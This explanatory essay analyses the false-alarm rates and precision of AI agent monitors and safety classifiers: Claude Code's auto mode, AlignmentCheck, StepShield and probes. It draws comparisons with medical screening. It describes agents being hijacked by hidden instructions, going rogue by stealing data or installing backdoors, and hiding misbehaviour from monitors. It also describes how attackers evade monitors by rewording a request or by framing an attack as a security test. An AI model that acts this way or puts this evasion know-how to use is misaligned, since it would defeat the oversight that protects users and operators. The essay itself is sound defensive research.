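Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a monitor that checks each action before it runs. The agent originally asked the user to approve commands and file changes, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. It is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). After a block, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks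 in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking for approval. A false alarm here does less harm than one that ends a conversation, so this monitor can be useful at a lower PPV.

Anthropic also measured how well people do the same job. In normal use, users approved 97% of requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers doing coding tasks, the researchers replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. Testers rejected about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Axelsson had expected this kind of inattention from security officers who get too many false alarms. However, the testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have had less reason to be careful.

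### Precision when attacks are rare

Researchers usually test agent monitors on data in which attacks are common. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or misbehaving agents. An agent is hijacked when instructions hidden in something it reads, such as an email or a web page, make it pursue an attacker's goal. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share.

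They then tested several detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic agent sessions involving email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks. Two of the detectors were trained on this set. One is a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, that scores a session based on which tools the agent called and ten features of its behaviour, such as the number of calls. The other is a small neural network that also uses the order of the calls. Both used the threshold that caught 80% of attacks in the training data.

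The third detector, AlignmentCheck, is a monitor released by Meta that needs no training on the benchmark. At each step, it gives a language model the user's original request and a list of the agent's actions so far, and asks whether the newest action pursues an aim that did not come from the user. It flags the session if any answer is yes. The table shows what each detector would do with 1,000 sessions if 20 of them were attacks.

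| Detector | AUROC | TPR | FPR | True alerts | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 15 | 188 | 7.6% |
| Neural network | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 14 | 44 | 23.8% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 17 | 217 | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 17 | 307 | 5.4% |

If attacks made up 0.1% of sessions, the logistic regression's PPV would be 0.4%.

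The type of harmless session matters as much as the prevalence. The logistic regression flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of hard negatives, which are harmless sessions that resemble attacks. At a prevalence of 2%, its PPV would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. The 7.6% in the table is for a mix in which 27% of the harmless sessions are hard negatives. As with the spectrum effect in medicine, a PPV calculated with the right prevalence can still be wrong by a large factor if the harmless cases in use differ from those in the test.

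A fourth detector, which read the full text of each session, had an AUROC of 0.999 and no false alarms in this test, but it had learned how the data were made. For example, the word "2026" appeared in 74% of ordinary harmless sessions in the training data but in 5% of attacked ones.

Abbasi and colleagues therefore also used AgentDojo, which has recordings of real models using tools. The detectors trained on AgentDrift did about as well as chance at separating the 2,294 hijacked sessions from the 392 harmless ones, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.52. AlignmentCheck had an AUROC of 0.93 with either language model, but it flagged 17.3% of harmless sessions with Llama 3.3 and 3.8% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. At a prevalence of 2%, those false-positive rates give PPVs of 9.6% and 32%.

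The second PPV has a wide 95% interval, from 20% to 59%, because it depends on about 15 false alarms. Some of these came from Claude refusing to judge a session, which the monitor's rule counts as a flag. On AgentDrift, Claude had the higher FPR, so a developer can't choose the better language model for this monitor from one benchmark.

### Other tests of agent monitors

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors that judge a coding agent's actions one step at a time. Language models wrote sessions in which an agent goes rogue, for example by stealing data or installing a hidden way back into a system, and a harmless session with the same task to match each one. The monitor with the best balance of results uses a small language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to judge each step. It flagged 95.4% of the rogue sessions and 5.6% of the matched harmless ones.

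In the larger test set, 8.1% of sessions were rogue. At that prevalence, the monitor's PPV would be 60%, but at a prevalence of 0.1%, the same TPR and FPR would give a PPV of about 1.7%. Both estimates are imprecise because the FPR comes from only 108 harmless sessions. The true FPR could be from about 2.6% to 11.6%, so the PPV at 8.1% prevalence could be between 42% and 76%. The matched sessions may also be harder to recognize as harmless than ordinary work, in which case the FPR would be lower in use.

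A second monitor searched each step for 847 suspicious text patterns. It flagged 86.1% of rogue sessions but also 77.8% of harmless ones, for a PPV of 8.9% at the same prevalence. Many of its true positives were accidental, because it usually flagged a harmless step before the agent did anything wrong. Only 23% of its detections came within three steps after the first rogue action, about the same as choosing a step at random. A session-level TPR can therefore include flags that would mislead an analyst about what happened.

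*PreAct-Bench* (2026) sets a harder task, in which a monitor has to predict an unethical action from the preparatory steps before it, each of which looks defensible on its own. The benchmark contains 1,000 sessions, half of them harmless. To count as informative, a monitor had to miss no more than 25% of unethical sessions and have a PPV of at least 70% at a prevalence of 8%. No model met both requirements.

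| Model | Unethical sessions missed | PPV at π = 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 13.9% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | 26.8% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.8% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 62.1% | 89.6% |

GPT-5.4's PPV of 100% means that it raised no false alarms in the test. If the test included all 500 harmless sessions, the true FPR could still be as high as 0.6% by the 3/n rule. At a prevalence of 0.1%, that FPR would reduce the PPV to about 10%. The 8% is also a rough stand-in, because it estimates how often users make malicious requests, and *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges that agents may misbehave at a different rate.

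Changing a monitor's instructions often reduces one type of error but increases the other. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 answers and agent records, with a harmless version of each example of misbehaviour. Models that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two error rates. Monitors instructed to quote evidence for each flag missed fewer safety violations but raised many more false alarms about them. For subtler problems, such as a model giving in to a user's wrong opinion, monitors raised few false alarms but missed a great deal, and asking for evidence helped little.

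Yang and colleagues also trained a small model as a monitor. Training it on insecure code reduced the share of insecure code it missed from 59% to zero, with an FPR of 3%, but it missed 86% of cases in which a coding model cheated on its task. Training it instead on examples of giving in to users lowered misses in almost every category but raised FPRs to between 64% and 93%. A monitor's low error rate on one kind of misbehaviour is therefore poor evidence of how it will perform on another.

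### Classifiers in use and their false alarms

Developers of deployed systems report much lower rates, partly because they set strict thresholds on ordinary traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a safeguard that Anthropic built to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They ran it on real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month without letting it block anything, and found that it would have refused 0.05% of requests.

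The 0.05% reported by Cunningham and colleagues is the share of all requests that the classifier flagged, including any that were really dangerous. The false positive rate can't be much higher than 0.05%, but the positive predictive value (PPV) is unknown. In a million requests, the classifier would flag about 500. If 10 of those were dangerous, the PPV would be 2%, and if 250 were, it would be 50%. An earlier version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with this figure, but a conversation can include several requests, so part of the difference may come from counting requests instead of conversations.

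Google DeepMind's results show how much an average can hide differences between users. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activity of the model it protects, so running it takes almost no extra compute. The table compares the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model used as a monitor.

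| Harmless input | Probe's FPR | Gemini 2.5 Flash's FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long coding prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Longer conversations about security | 11.5% | 19.7% |

Suppose that 5% of harmless prompts are security questions and the rest are ordinary. The probe's overall FPR would be 1.0%, and a third of its false alarms would come from the security questions. Kramár and colleagues accepted this imbalance deliberately. When choosing the threshold, they gave a false alarm on an ordinary prompt 25 times the weight of one on a security question. A defender who asks about vulnerabilities all day would therefore see a false-alarm rate much higher than 1.0%.

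Anthropic has published rare evidence of how often flags in real use indicate a serious problem. It used a model to regrade coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, and 2.4% of those with auto mode, the agent had taken a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. These percentages are the flags' PPV for that target, but the flags may still have been right about less serious harm or harm that a user requested.

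### Cheap checks before expensive ones

Running a capable language model on every request is expensive, so developers often use a cheap classifier first and a better one on what it flags. If the first stage can only pass items on, the FPR of the whole system is

FPR of both = FPR of the first × share of its false flags that the second repeats.

The first stage can then have a fairly high FPR without overwhelming anyone, because most of its false flags never become alerts. Anthropic's weapons safeguard works roughly this way. A probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide which of those to refuse. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this uses about a fortieth of the computation needed to run their earlier single classifier on every exchange.

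Claude Code's auto mode also has two stages. gu-log (2026), summarising Anthropic's engineering post, reports their false-positive rates on 10,000 real tool calls. The first row of the table counts all flags, and the second row counts only false flags.

| System | Unit | Flagged by first stage, per million | Flagged in the end, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons safeguard | Exchanges | 55,000 | 500 |
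| Claude Code's auto mode | Harmless tool calls | 85,000 | 4,000 |

The second stage can also clear harmful actions. In a test on 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, auto mode's first stage missed 6.6% and both stages together missed 17%, according to BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?*. Even with the extra misses, the second stage raises the likelihood ratio from about 11 to about 208. If one tool call in 1,000 were harmful in this way, the PPV would rise from 1.1% to 17%. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

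A second stage helps less if it makes the same mistakes on harmless items as the first, as with two medical tests. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with a larger classifier's scores than two ordinary classifiers' scores agreed with each other. They measured this on attempted attacks, so it shows that the probe adds information about which attacks to catch, but not whether the two stages share false alarms.

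Google DeepMind's version of the design uses two thresholds. The probe clears prompts with low scores, flags those with high scores, and sends only the uncertain ones in between to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either monitor alone, though the difference was within the margin of error. The language model can't correct a false alarm that the probe scored above the upper threshold, because it never receives that prompt.

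The risk is greater if the first stage is poor. Felicia and colleagues tried a similar design with their text-pattern monitor first and the language model second. The combination flagged 44.4% of harmless sessions, compared with 5.6% for the language model alone, because the pattern monitor could raise an alert without the language model checking it. It also caught fewer rogue sessions, 75.9% instead of 95.4%. An unreliable first stage should not be able to raise alerts on its own. Even if it only chooses which items to pass on, it can cause misses by clearing the wrong ones.

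### How false alarms accumulate over a session

The two stages of auto mode reduce the FPR for a single tool call, but an agent may make hundreds of calls in a session. If a monitor flags each harmless step with probability f, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| FPR per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
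| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.4% | 3.9% | 33% | 98% |

If a bad session contains only one harmful step, a monitor is barely more likely to flag it when the session is longer, but each extra harmless step is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose one session in 1,000 has such a step, and the monitor catches it 90% of the time and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless steps. If every session had one step, 47% of flagged sessions would be bad. If every session had 100 steps, about 1% would be.

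Real errors are rarely independent. If something that stays the same throughout a session triggers the monitor, such as a legitimate task that involves passwords, the monitor may flag that session many times and not flag most others. In the extreme case, it flags every step in 0.1% of harmless sessions and no step in the rest, so the FPR per session is also 0.1%, however long the sessions are. The same 0.1% FPR per step can therefore produce false alarms in 0.1% to 9.5% of 100-step sessions, so a developer has to measure the FPR per session directly.

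Dependence between errors also affects rules that wait for several flags. If errors were independent and occurred on 0.4% of calls, three false blocks in a row would be extremely rare. When auto mode's limit of three stops a harmless session, the classifier is probably misjudging the same task repeatedly. Additional flags from the same monitor are then weak evidence that something is wrong.

Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included at least one block, and presents this as evidence that auto mode is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But if the false positive rate at Gusto were 0.4% per call and errors were independent, false alarms alone would produce a block in about 10% of sessions with 26 harmless calls. Distinguishing these explanations would require checking whether the blocked actions were harmful.

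False alarms also accumulate within a single text, because a classifier that scores every token has many chances to make a mistake. Kramár and colleagues tested a probe that picks out the highest-scoring tokens in a prompt. Its FPR was 1.1% on short coding prompts but 82% on long ones, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The probe they selected averages scores over windows of ten tokens before it takes the highest, and its FPR rose only from 0.7% on the short prompts to 1.2% on the long ones. Cunningham and colleagues also train their probe on averages over 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger a refusal.

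### A baseline for each task

Many of these false alarms come from tasks that look suspicious even when an agent does them properly. The counterpart of difficulty calibration would compare each session with harmless sessions of the same task:

calibrated score = session's score − average score of harmless runs of the same task.

Suppose a monitor gives a suspicion score of 0.70 to an agent running a security test and 0.50 to an agent arranging a calendar. Harmless security tests average 0.68 because they involve scanning for weaknesses and trying passwords, while harmless calendar tasks average 0.05. Subtracting these averages gives calibrated scores of 0.02 and 0.45, so an analyst should review the calendar session first.

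A developer could build such a baseline in four steps.

1. Sort sessions into types of task using the user's request. If the agent's actions determined the type, a hijacked calendar agent that started scanning a network might get the baseline for security tests.
2. Run the agent several times on each type of task, check that it behaved properly, and average the monitor's scores.
3. Subtract that average from the score of each new session of the same type.
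4. Choose a threshold using harmless sessions that played no part in the averages.

An invented example shows how much this could help. The monitor's scores are on a logit scale and follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Harmless calendar sessions average −3, and harmless security tests average 1. A hijack is equally likely in both kinds of session and adds 3 to the score. Security tests make up 5% of sessions. Both rules in the table catch half of all hijacks.

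| Threshold | | Calendar tasks | Security tests | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same raw score for every task | TPR | 47% | 100% | 50% |
| | FPR | 0.11% | 82% | 4.2% |
| Same distance above the task's baseline | TPR | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| | FPR | 0.13% | 0.13% | 0.13% |

If one session in 1,000 is hijacked, the baseline raises the PPV from 1.2% to 27%. Almost all of the gain comes from the monitor no longer flagging most harmless security tests. But it also misses half of the hijacked security tests, while the raw threshold would have caught them all.

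The example assumes that the developer knows each baseline exactly. If the developer estimated each baseline from only one harmless run, the FPR would rise from 0.13% to 1.7%, because chance variation in that run adds to the variation in the session. With ten runs per task, it would be about 0.21%. New tasks have no earlier runs, so a developer would have to estimate their baselines from similar tasks, with a larger error.

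A baseline can also hide misbehaviour that is part of the agent's routine. If an agent copies passwords into a log every time it installs software, and nobody notices while preparing the harmless runs, the baseline will include the monitor's scores for that behaviour, and later sessions with the same behaviour will look normal. Subtracting the baseline also leaves out the prior probability of a hijack, so if hijacks are more common in some tasks than in others, the developer has to add that information back.

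None of the benchmark papers above reports a test of this correction, and Abbasi and colleagues mention none in the eleven evaluations they audited. The most similar method they list is Skynet, a detector that learns from harmless sessions alone. Researchers could run a first test on StepShield, PreAct-Bench and AutoMonitor-Bench, which all pair harmful examples with harmless ones for the same task, but the baselines would be noisy because each task has only one harmless example.

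### Resetting thresholds in a new domain

In the closest measurement, Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on four of AgentDrift's five domains and tested them on the fifth, where all the tools were new. The logistic regression detector flagged between 50% and 72% of harmless sessions, compared with 12% to 32% when its training data included that domain.

Much of this came from a constant error. The logistic regression recognised none of the tools, so that part of its input was the same for every session and added the same amount to every score. This pushed harmless sessions over the threshold along with attacks. Subtracting a baseline for the domain would cancel the error.

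Another detector, which turns the text of each step into numbers, had no untrained inputs of this kind but still needed different thresholds. Its FPR rose from 0.1% to between 4.6% and 10.6% in three of the new domains. In the other two, its TPR fell to 34.5% for banking and 62.0% for email. It still ranked sessions well within every new domain, with AUROCs of at least 0.90, so a correct baseline could help it considerably.

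Abbasi and colleagues tried resetting the thresholds of the first two detectors. They took 200 sessions from the new domain, without knowing which were attacks, and moved each threshold until the detector flagged the same share of sessions as it had in familiar domains. The logistic regression's average FPR fell to between 22% and 31%, a large improvement but still above the original 19%. When 2% of sessions were attacks, the reset cut the neural network's TPR to between 12% and 27%. It would find between two and six of the 20 attacks in 1,000 sessions, compared with about 14 in familiar domains.

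The reset restored the number of alerts but not the detector's ability to tell attacks from harmless sessions. In the new domains, the neural network's AUROC had fallen to between 0.64 and 0.74, and moving a threshold for a whole domain can't change the ranking within it. A baseline for each task would change the order of sessions from different tasks, but not the order within a single task, so it couldn't fix a detector that ranks sessions from the same task poorly.

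Changing the training reduced false alarms from unknown tool names better than the reset did. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names from the neural network at test time, within familiar domains, its FPR rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. They trained another version with a random fifth of the tool names hidden, and its FPR stayed between 5.3% and 7.0% however many names they hid at test time.

Sample size also limits what a reset can achieve. Even if the monitor flagged none of 200 harmless sessions, its FPR could still be as high as 1.5% by the 3/n rule, and someone would first have to check that the sessions were harmless.

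## Where the comparison with medical screening breaks

It is hard to confirm that 200 agent sessions were harmless, because there is no equivalent of a biopsy for a session. A doctor can usually settle a positive screening result with a tissue sample, a genetic test or a few years of follow-up. Follow-up also reveals many missed cases, since an undetected tumour tends to grow until it causes symptoms. By contrast, misbehaviour that a monitor misses may never be discovered.

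### Disagreement about what counts as a true alarm

Developers who test for leaks are better off than doctors in this respect, because they can search their own training records. Developers who monitor agents are worse off, because whether an act was misaligned can depend on what the user meant, what a policy covers and what the agent could have known.

Several studies have measured how often people agree on such questions. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compares two people's judgments of conversations between AI agents and customers. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), pairs of paid annotators looked for persuasion, deception and coercion in conversations between AI agents. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians rated a chatbot's replies to people in distress. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three annotators labelled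 the individual actions of agents that operate a computer.

| What people judged | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent handled the customer's request correctly | 84% | 0.69 |
| Whether the agent followed the company's policy | 74% | 0.31 |
| Whether one agent persuaded, deceived or coerced another | 68% | 0.27 |
| Whether a reply to a distressed person was desirable | 71–77% | – |
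| Whether a single computer action was misaligned, and how | – | 0.84 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The chance-corrected agreement score is 0 when reviewers agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. On policy compliance, the two reviewers agreed 65% of the time at first and 74% later. But by then both were also calling conversations compliant more often, so they would have agreed about 63% of the time by chance.

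The high agreement on computer actions suggests that reviewers do better with a narrow, concrete question. Before the three began, an experienced annotator had also removed uninformative steps, such as clicks on empty parts of the screen. But a series of acceptable actions can produce a result the user never wanted.

Reviewers' mistakes distort a monitor's measured PPV most when the true PPV is low. Suppose a monitor raises 1,000 alerts, of which 100 are correct. If reviewers confirm 80% of the correct alerts and wrongly confirm 20% of the false ones, they will confirm 80 + 180 = 260 alerts. The measured PPV will be 26%, although the true PPV is 10%.

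### Estimating how common the target is

Cancer registries and long follow-up studies give screening programmes a reasonable idea of prevalence. The operator of a monitor often knows only the share of items it flags, r. The earlier formula for working back from this share,

π = (r − FPR) / (TPR − FPR),

is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. The numerator removes the flags that would appear even if there were no targets. The denominator is the amount by which the flag rate would rise if every item were a target instead of none.

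With a TPR of 90%, an FPR of 1% and a flag rate of 1.05%, the estimated prevalence is about 0.06%. The next table shows how much this estimate depends on the FPR.

| Assumed FPR | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.17% |
| 1.0% | 0.06% |
| 1.1% | −0.06% |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false positive rate (FPR) can triple the prevalence estimate of 0.06% or make it negative, which is impossible. To reduce the standard error to 0.03 percentage points, half the estimate, the operator would have to measure the FPR on about 160,000 items known to be harmless.

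Medical researchers have this problem too. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) apply the correction to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from zero to nearly 10%. About four-fifths of the variance comes from the estimate of the test's specificity, which was based on only 32 people without HIV. Edwards and colleagues think the lack of good information about error rates may be the main reason researchers seldom use the correction.

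OpenAI's figures on users in distress are low enough for this to matter. The company estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It warned that small differences in measurement could change such numbers significantly. If the 0.07% were simply the share of users flagged, with no correction for false positives, a false positive rate of only 0.035% would mean that half of those users were flagged wrongly.

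#### Sampling where violations are likely

The image-sharing platform Pinterest measures rare violations every day. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how it estimates the share of views that go to content breaking a given rule. The system samples items with many views and high risk scores more often than others, and a language model labels the sample. The system weights each item by the inverse of its chance of selection, so oversampling risky items doesn't inflate the estimate. In three policy areas, using the risk scores made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample.

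The language model still produces false positives. If 0.1% of views go to violations, a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1% means that about half of the measured violations are false positives. Pinterest therefore has people check a random subsample chosen with the same probabilities, and applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the FPR reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. Checking a more convenient sample could give the wrong FPR if the model errs more often on risky or widely viewed items. Dobi and colleagues do not publish the actual prevalences, so outsiders can't judge how well this works for the rarest violations.

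An operator of monitors could sample conversations in the same way, but would still have to look for targets among the low-scoring ones. Suppose a monitor flags the 10,000 highest-scoring conversations out of a million. Reviewers read 1,000 of these and find 50 harmful ones, then read 1,000 of the other 990,000 and find none. They would estimate that 500 of the flagged conversations are harmful. But by the 3/n rule, the unflagged conversations could contain almost 3,000 more, so the monitor's TPR could be anywhere from about 14% to 100%.

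#### When one correction doesn't fit every case

The correction also fails when a judge misses nearly all targets. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language model that checked a company's transaction agents and caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect the agents had. If a judge with a TPR of 20% flags 10% of conversations and raises no false alarms, the true defect rate is 50%. But the paper's judge flagged nothing in one batch, and no correction can recover a defect rate from zero flags.

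*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that applying one set of error rates to several models can create false differences between them. Suppose two models each misbehave in 1% of sessions, and a judge catches 90% of those sessions. The judge's FPR is 0.5% on the first model and 1% on the second, perhaps because the second writes in a more alarming style. If a researcher uses the average FPR of 0.75% for both, the corrected estimates of misbehavior are 0.7% and 1.3%, so the second model seems to misbehave almost twice as often.

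Human reviewers' error rates also vary with difficulty. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a 2026 study of industrial vibration alarms, gave reviewers a blind test on the hardest cases, and they wrongly confirmed 58% of the harmless ones. The study therefore applied the Rogan–Gladen correction separately to groups of different difficulty. It assumed a reviewer false positive rate of 5% to 10% for clear cases and 15% to 30% for a group with many hard ones. These wide ranges leave the corrected prevalence uncertain, but a single average rate would hide that uncertainty.

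### Targets that change in response to the test

Misuse of an AI system can rise within days if a new attack method spreads, and attackers can change their methods when a monitor blocks them. The prevalence of cancer usually changes slowly, and tumours don't change in response to scans to avoid being detected. Infectious diseases can surge, and bacteria evolve resistance to drugs, but neither involves anyone studying a screening test to pass it.

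The table shows a monitor with an FPR of 0.1% as harmful sessions surge tenfold. In the last row, attackers have also reduced its TPR from 90% to 10%.

| Per million sessions | Harmful | Caught | False alerts | All alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the surge | 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 | 8% |
| Surge with the old methods | 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 1,899 | 47% |
| Surge with evasion | 1,000 | 100 | 999 | 1,099 | 9% |

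The operator sees almost the same number of alerts in the last row as in the first, although ten times as many sessions are harmful. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still use the old TPR, so it would estimate about 110 harmful sessions instead of 1,000.

Attackers can also reword a request and try again. If each version had a 10% chance of getting past a monitor, independently of the others, 20 attempts would give an 88% chance that at least one succeeded. Repeated attempts from one account are themselves a warning sign, but an attacker can spread them over several accounts.

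Difficulty calibration gives attackers another way to avoid detection. If a monitor's baseline suspicion score is higher for security tests, someone planning an attack can describe it as a security test so that a high score looks normal. A patient in medical screening can't choose her age or the length of her pregnancy to make a result look normal.

Models may adapt too if developers train them in a way that rewards avoiding alerts. An agent could then learn to hide misbehaviour instead of stopping it. In OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), monitoring agents without encouraging them to hide or evade is a problem in its own right.

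Operators can change a monitor in hours, whereas a new medical test may need years of trials. Frequent measurement also helps them notice a surge in violations. Dobi and colleagues calculate that Pinterest, with 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, can detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in the prevalence of violations from one week to the next. This assumes that each day's error is independent and that the labels stay equally accurate, but their accuracy may shift if violators change their methods.

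### Errors that arrive in clusters

Most false alarms in a medical screening programme have separate causes. One woman's harmless cyst doesn't make the next woman's mammogram look suspicious, although errors can cluster, for example when a laboratory uses a faulty batch of chemicals. False alarms from an AI monitor can share a cause more easily, because a developer may run thousands of copies of the same agent. If one copy has a harmless habit that the monitor mistakes for misconduct, the others probably have it too.

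A large test can therefore contain much less information than its size suggests. If the test sessions come in groups of m, and the errors within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent sessions is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ).

Suppose a developer tests a monitor on 10,000 harmless sessions, 100 runs of each of 100 tasks, and gets no false alarms. The highest false positive rate compatible with this result, by the 3/n rule, depends heavily on ρ, the correlation between runs of the same task.

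| Correlation within a task | Effective number of sessions | Upper limit on the FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 917 | 0.33% |
| 0.5 | 198 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 100 | 3% |

When the correlation is high, more runs of the same tasks would hardly lower the limit, so the developer would need more tasks. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within the scope of an assignment, accounts for the correlation by resampling whole tasks instead of single runs when it calculates its margins of error.

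Errors can also persist over time. In Pinterest's system, one widely viewed item with a wrong label can distort the estimate for several days in a row. Averaging seven independent daily measurements reduces the standard error by a factor of about 2.6. If the errors on any two days had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would be twice as large as an operator who assumed independence would expect.

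Clusters of false alerts also strain staff in a different way. A monitor with an FPR of 0.01% would raise about 100 false alerts in a million harmless sessions a day. Suppose an update then makes agents start reading a certain configuration file, and the monitor wrongly flags this as theft in 2% of sessions. Staff would face 20,000 alerts the next day. If this happened once in 200 days, the average would be about 200 false alerts a day, so an average FPR is a poor guide to how many reviewers the operator needs.

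However, an analyst who recognises the cause may be able to clear all 20,000 together, while a doctor must examine each patient. The risk is that the analyst also clears a real theft involving the same file.

### Reruns and copies without the item

A doctor can't find out what a patient's blood test would have shown without the disease, so a laboratory compares the patient's result with those of other people. AI developers can often make the equivalent comparison on the same item. They can train a reference model without a particular photograph, as LiRA does, and compare its performance on that photograph with the original model's. Of all the differences from medicine, this one favours difficulty calibration most.

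Agents allow a similar experiment. Suppose an agent read an email containing hidden instructions and then sent a payment. The developer could run the task 50 times with the email intact and 50 times with the instructions removed. If the agent sent the payment in 45 of the runs with the instructions and none of the runs without them, the instructions almost certainly caused it. By the 3/n rule, the payment would occur in at most about 6% of runs without them. If the agent sent the payment about equally often in both sets, it was probably a normal part of the task.

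Such an experiment can show what caused an action, but people still have to decide whether the action was wrong. The experiment also requires a realistic copy of the original situation, including websites and files that may have changed since. An agent may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes simulated deployment among the company's methods and discusses models' awareness of evaluations.

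#### Measuring failures too rare to see

Reruns can also measure how often a model fails, but measuring very rare failures takes a great many reruns. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a 0.1% chance of appearing in a test of 10,000. In a billion conversations, it would occur about 100 times. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) warn that behaviour nobody saw during development may become prominent at this scale.

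They adapt a solution from physics called importance sampling. The researcher makes the rare outcome more likely, then gives each result a weight to undo the change:

weight = probability under the real model / probability under the altered model.

Suppose a particular failure has a probability of 1 in 100,000 under the real model and 1 in 10 under an altered one. A thousand runs of the altered model would produce about 100 failures, each with a weight of 1/10,000. The weighted total is 0.01 failures in 1,000 runs, or the correct rate of 1 in 100,000. Dorman and colleagues demonstrated the approach on a small model that writes children's stories, where the rare events included stories that were very hard to read.

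Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, apply a related three-step method to failures that safety training has made rare. Their main example is a model trained to write programs that always take the same time to compare two secret codes. It fails if it writes an ordinary comparison, whose running time can reveal information about the secret. Two thousand runs usually produced no failures, which shows only that the failure rate is probably below 0.15%.

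1. Measure how the safety training changed the probability of each next token. Reverse that change, and continue past the original model until failures become common.
2. Find a strength of reversal at which the logarithm of the failure rate still changes steadily. This step doesn't require anyone to label failures.
3. Run the model at that strength, label the results, and use the failures and their token probabilities to estimate the rate at normal strength.

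In the example, 124 of 1,024 runs (12%) failed at the chosen strength. The safety-trained model was 5.5 steps from that strength, where one step is the size of the change the training made. If each step divided the failure rate by 5, the final rate would be about 0.0017%. Dividing by 6 instead would give about 0.0006%, so a small error in the trend makes a large difference to the result.

Even so, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of directly measured rates. The method estimated failure rates of about 1 in 100,000 using up to about 1,000 labelled runs, where direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands. Reichherzer and colleagues also mention that a test of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini found no cases of one kind of misconduct in 2,800 runs. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could be as high as 0.11%.

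ALE requires access to the model before and after safety training, including full token probabilities. It estimates how often a known type of failure occurs on given prompts. How common the failure is in real use also depends on how often people send such prompts, so an operator would still have to sample real traffic.

### Who benefits and who bears the cost

Medical screening is meant to help the person tested. The benefit of a true positive and the harm of a false positive mostly fall on the same patient, who can weigh them and decline the test. AI monitoring often protects people other than the user, such as the potential victims of a cyberattack, while a false alarm harms the user by stopping their work or letting a stranger read their private conversation. Medicine has some similar cases, such as testing donated blood to protect recipients.

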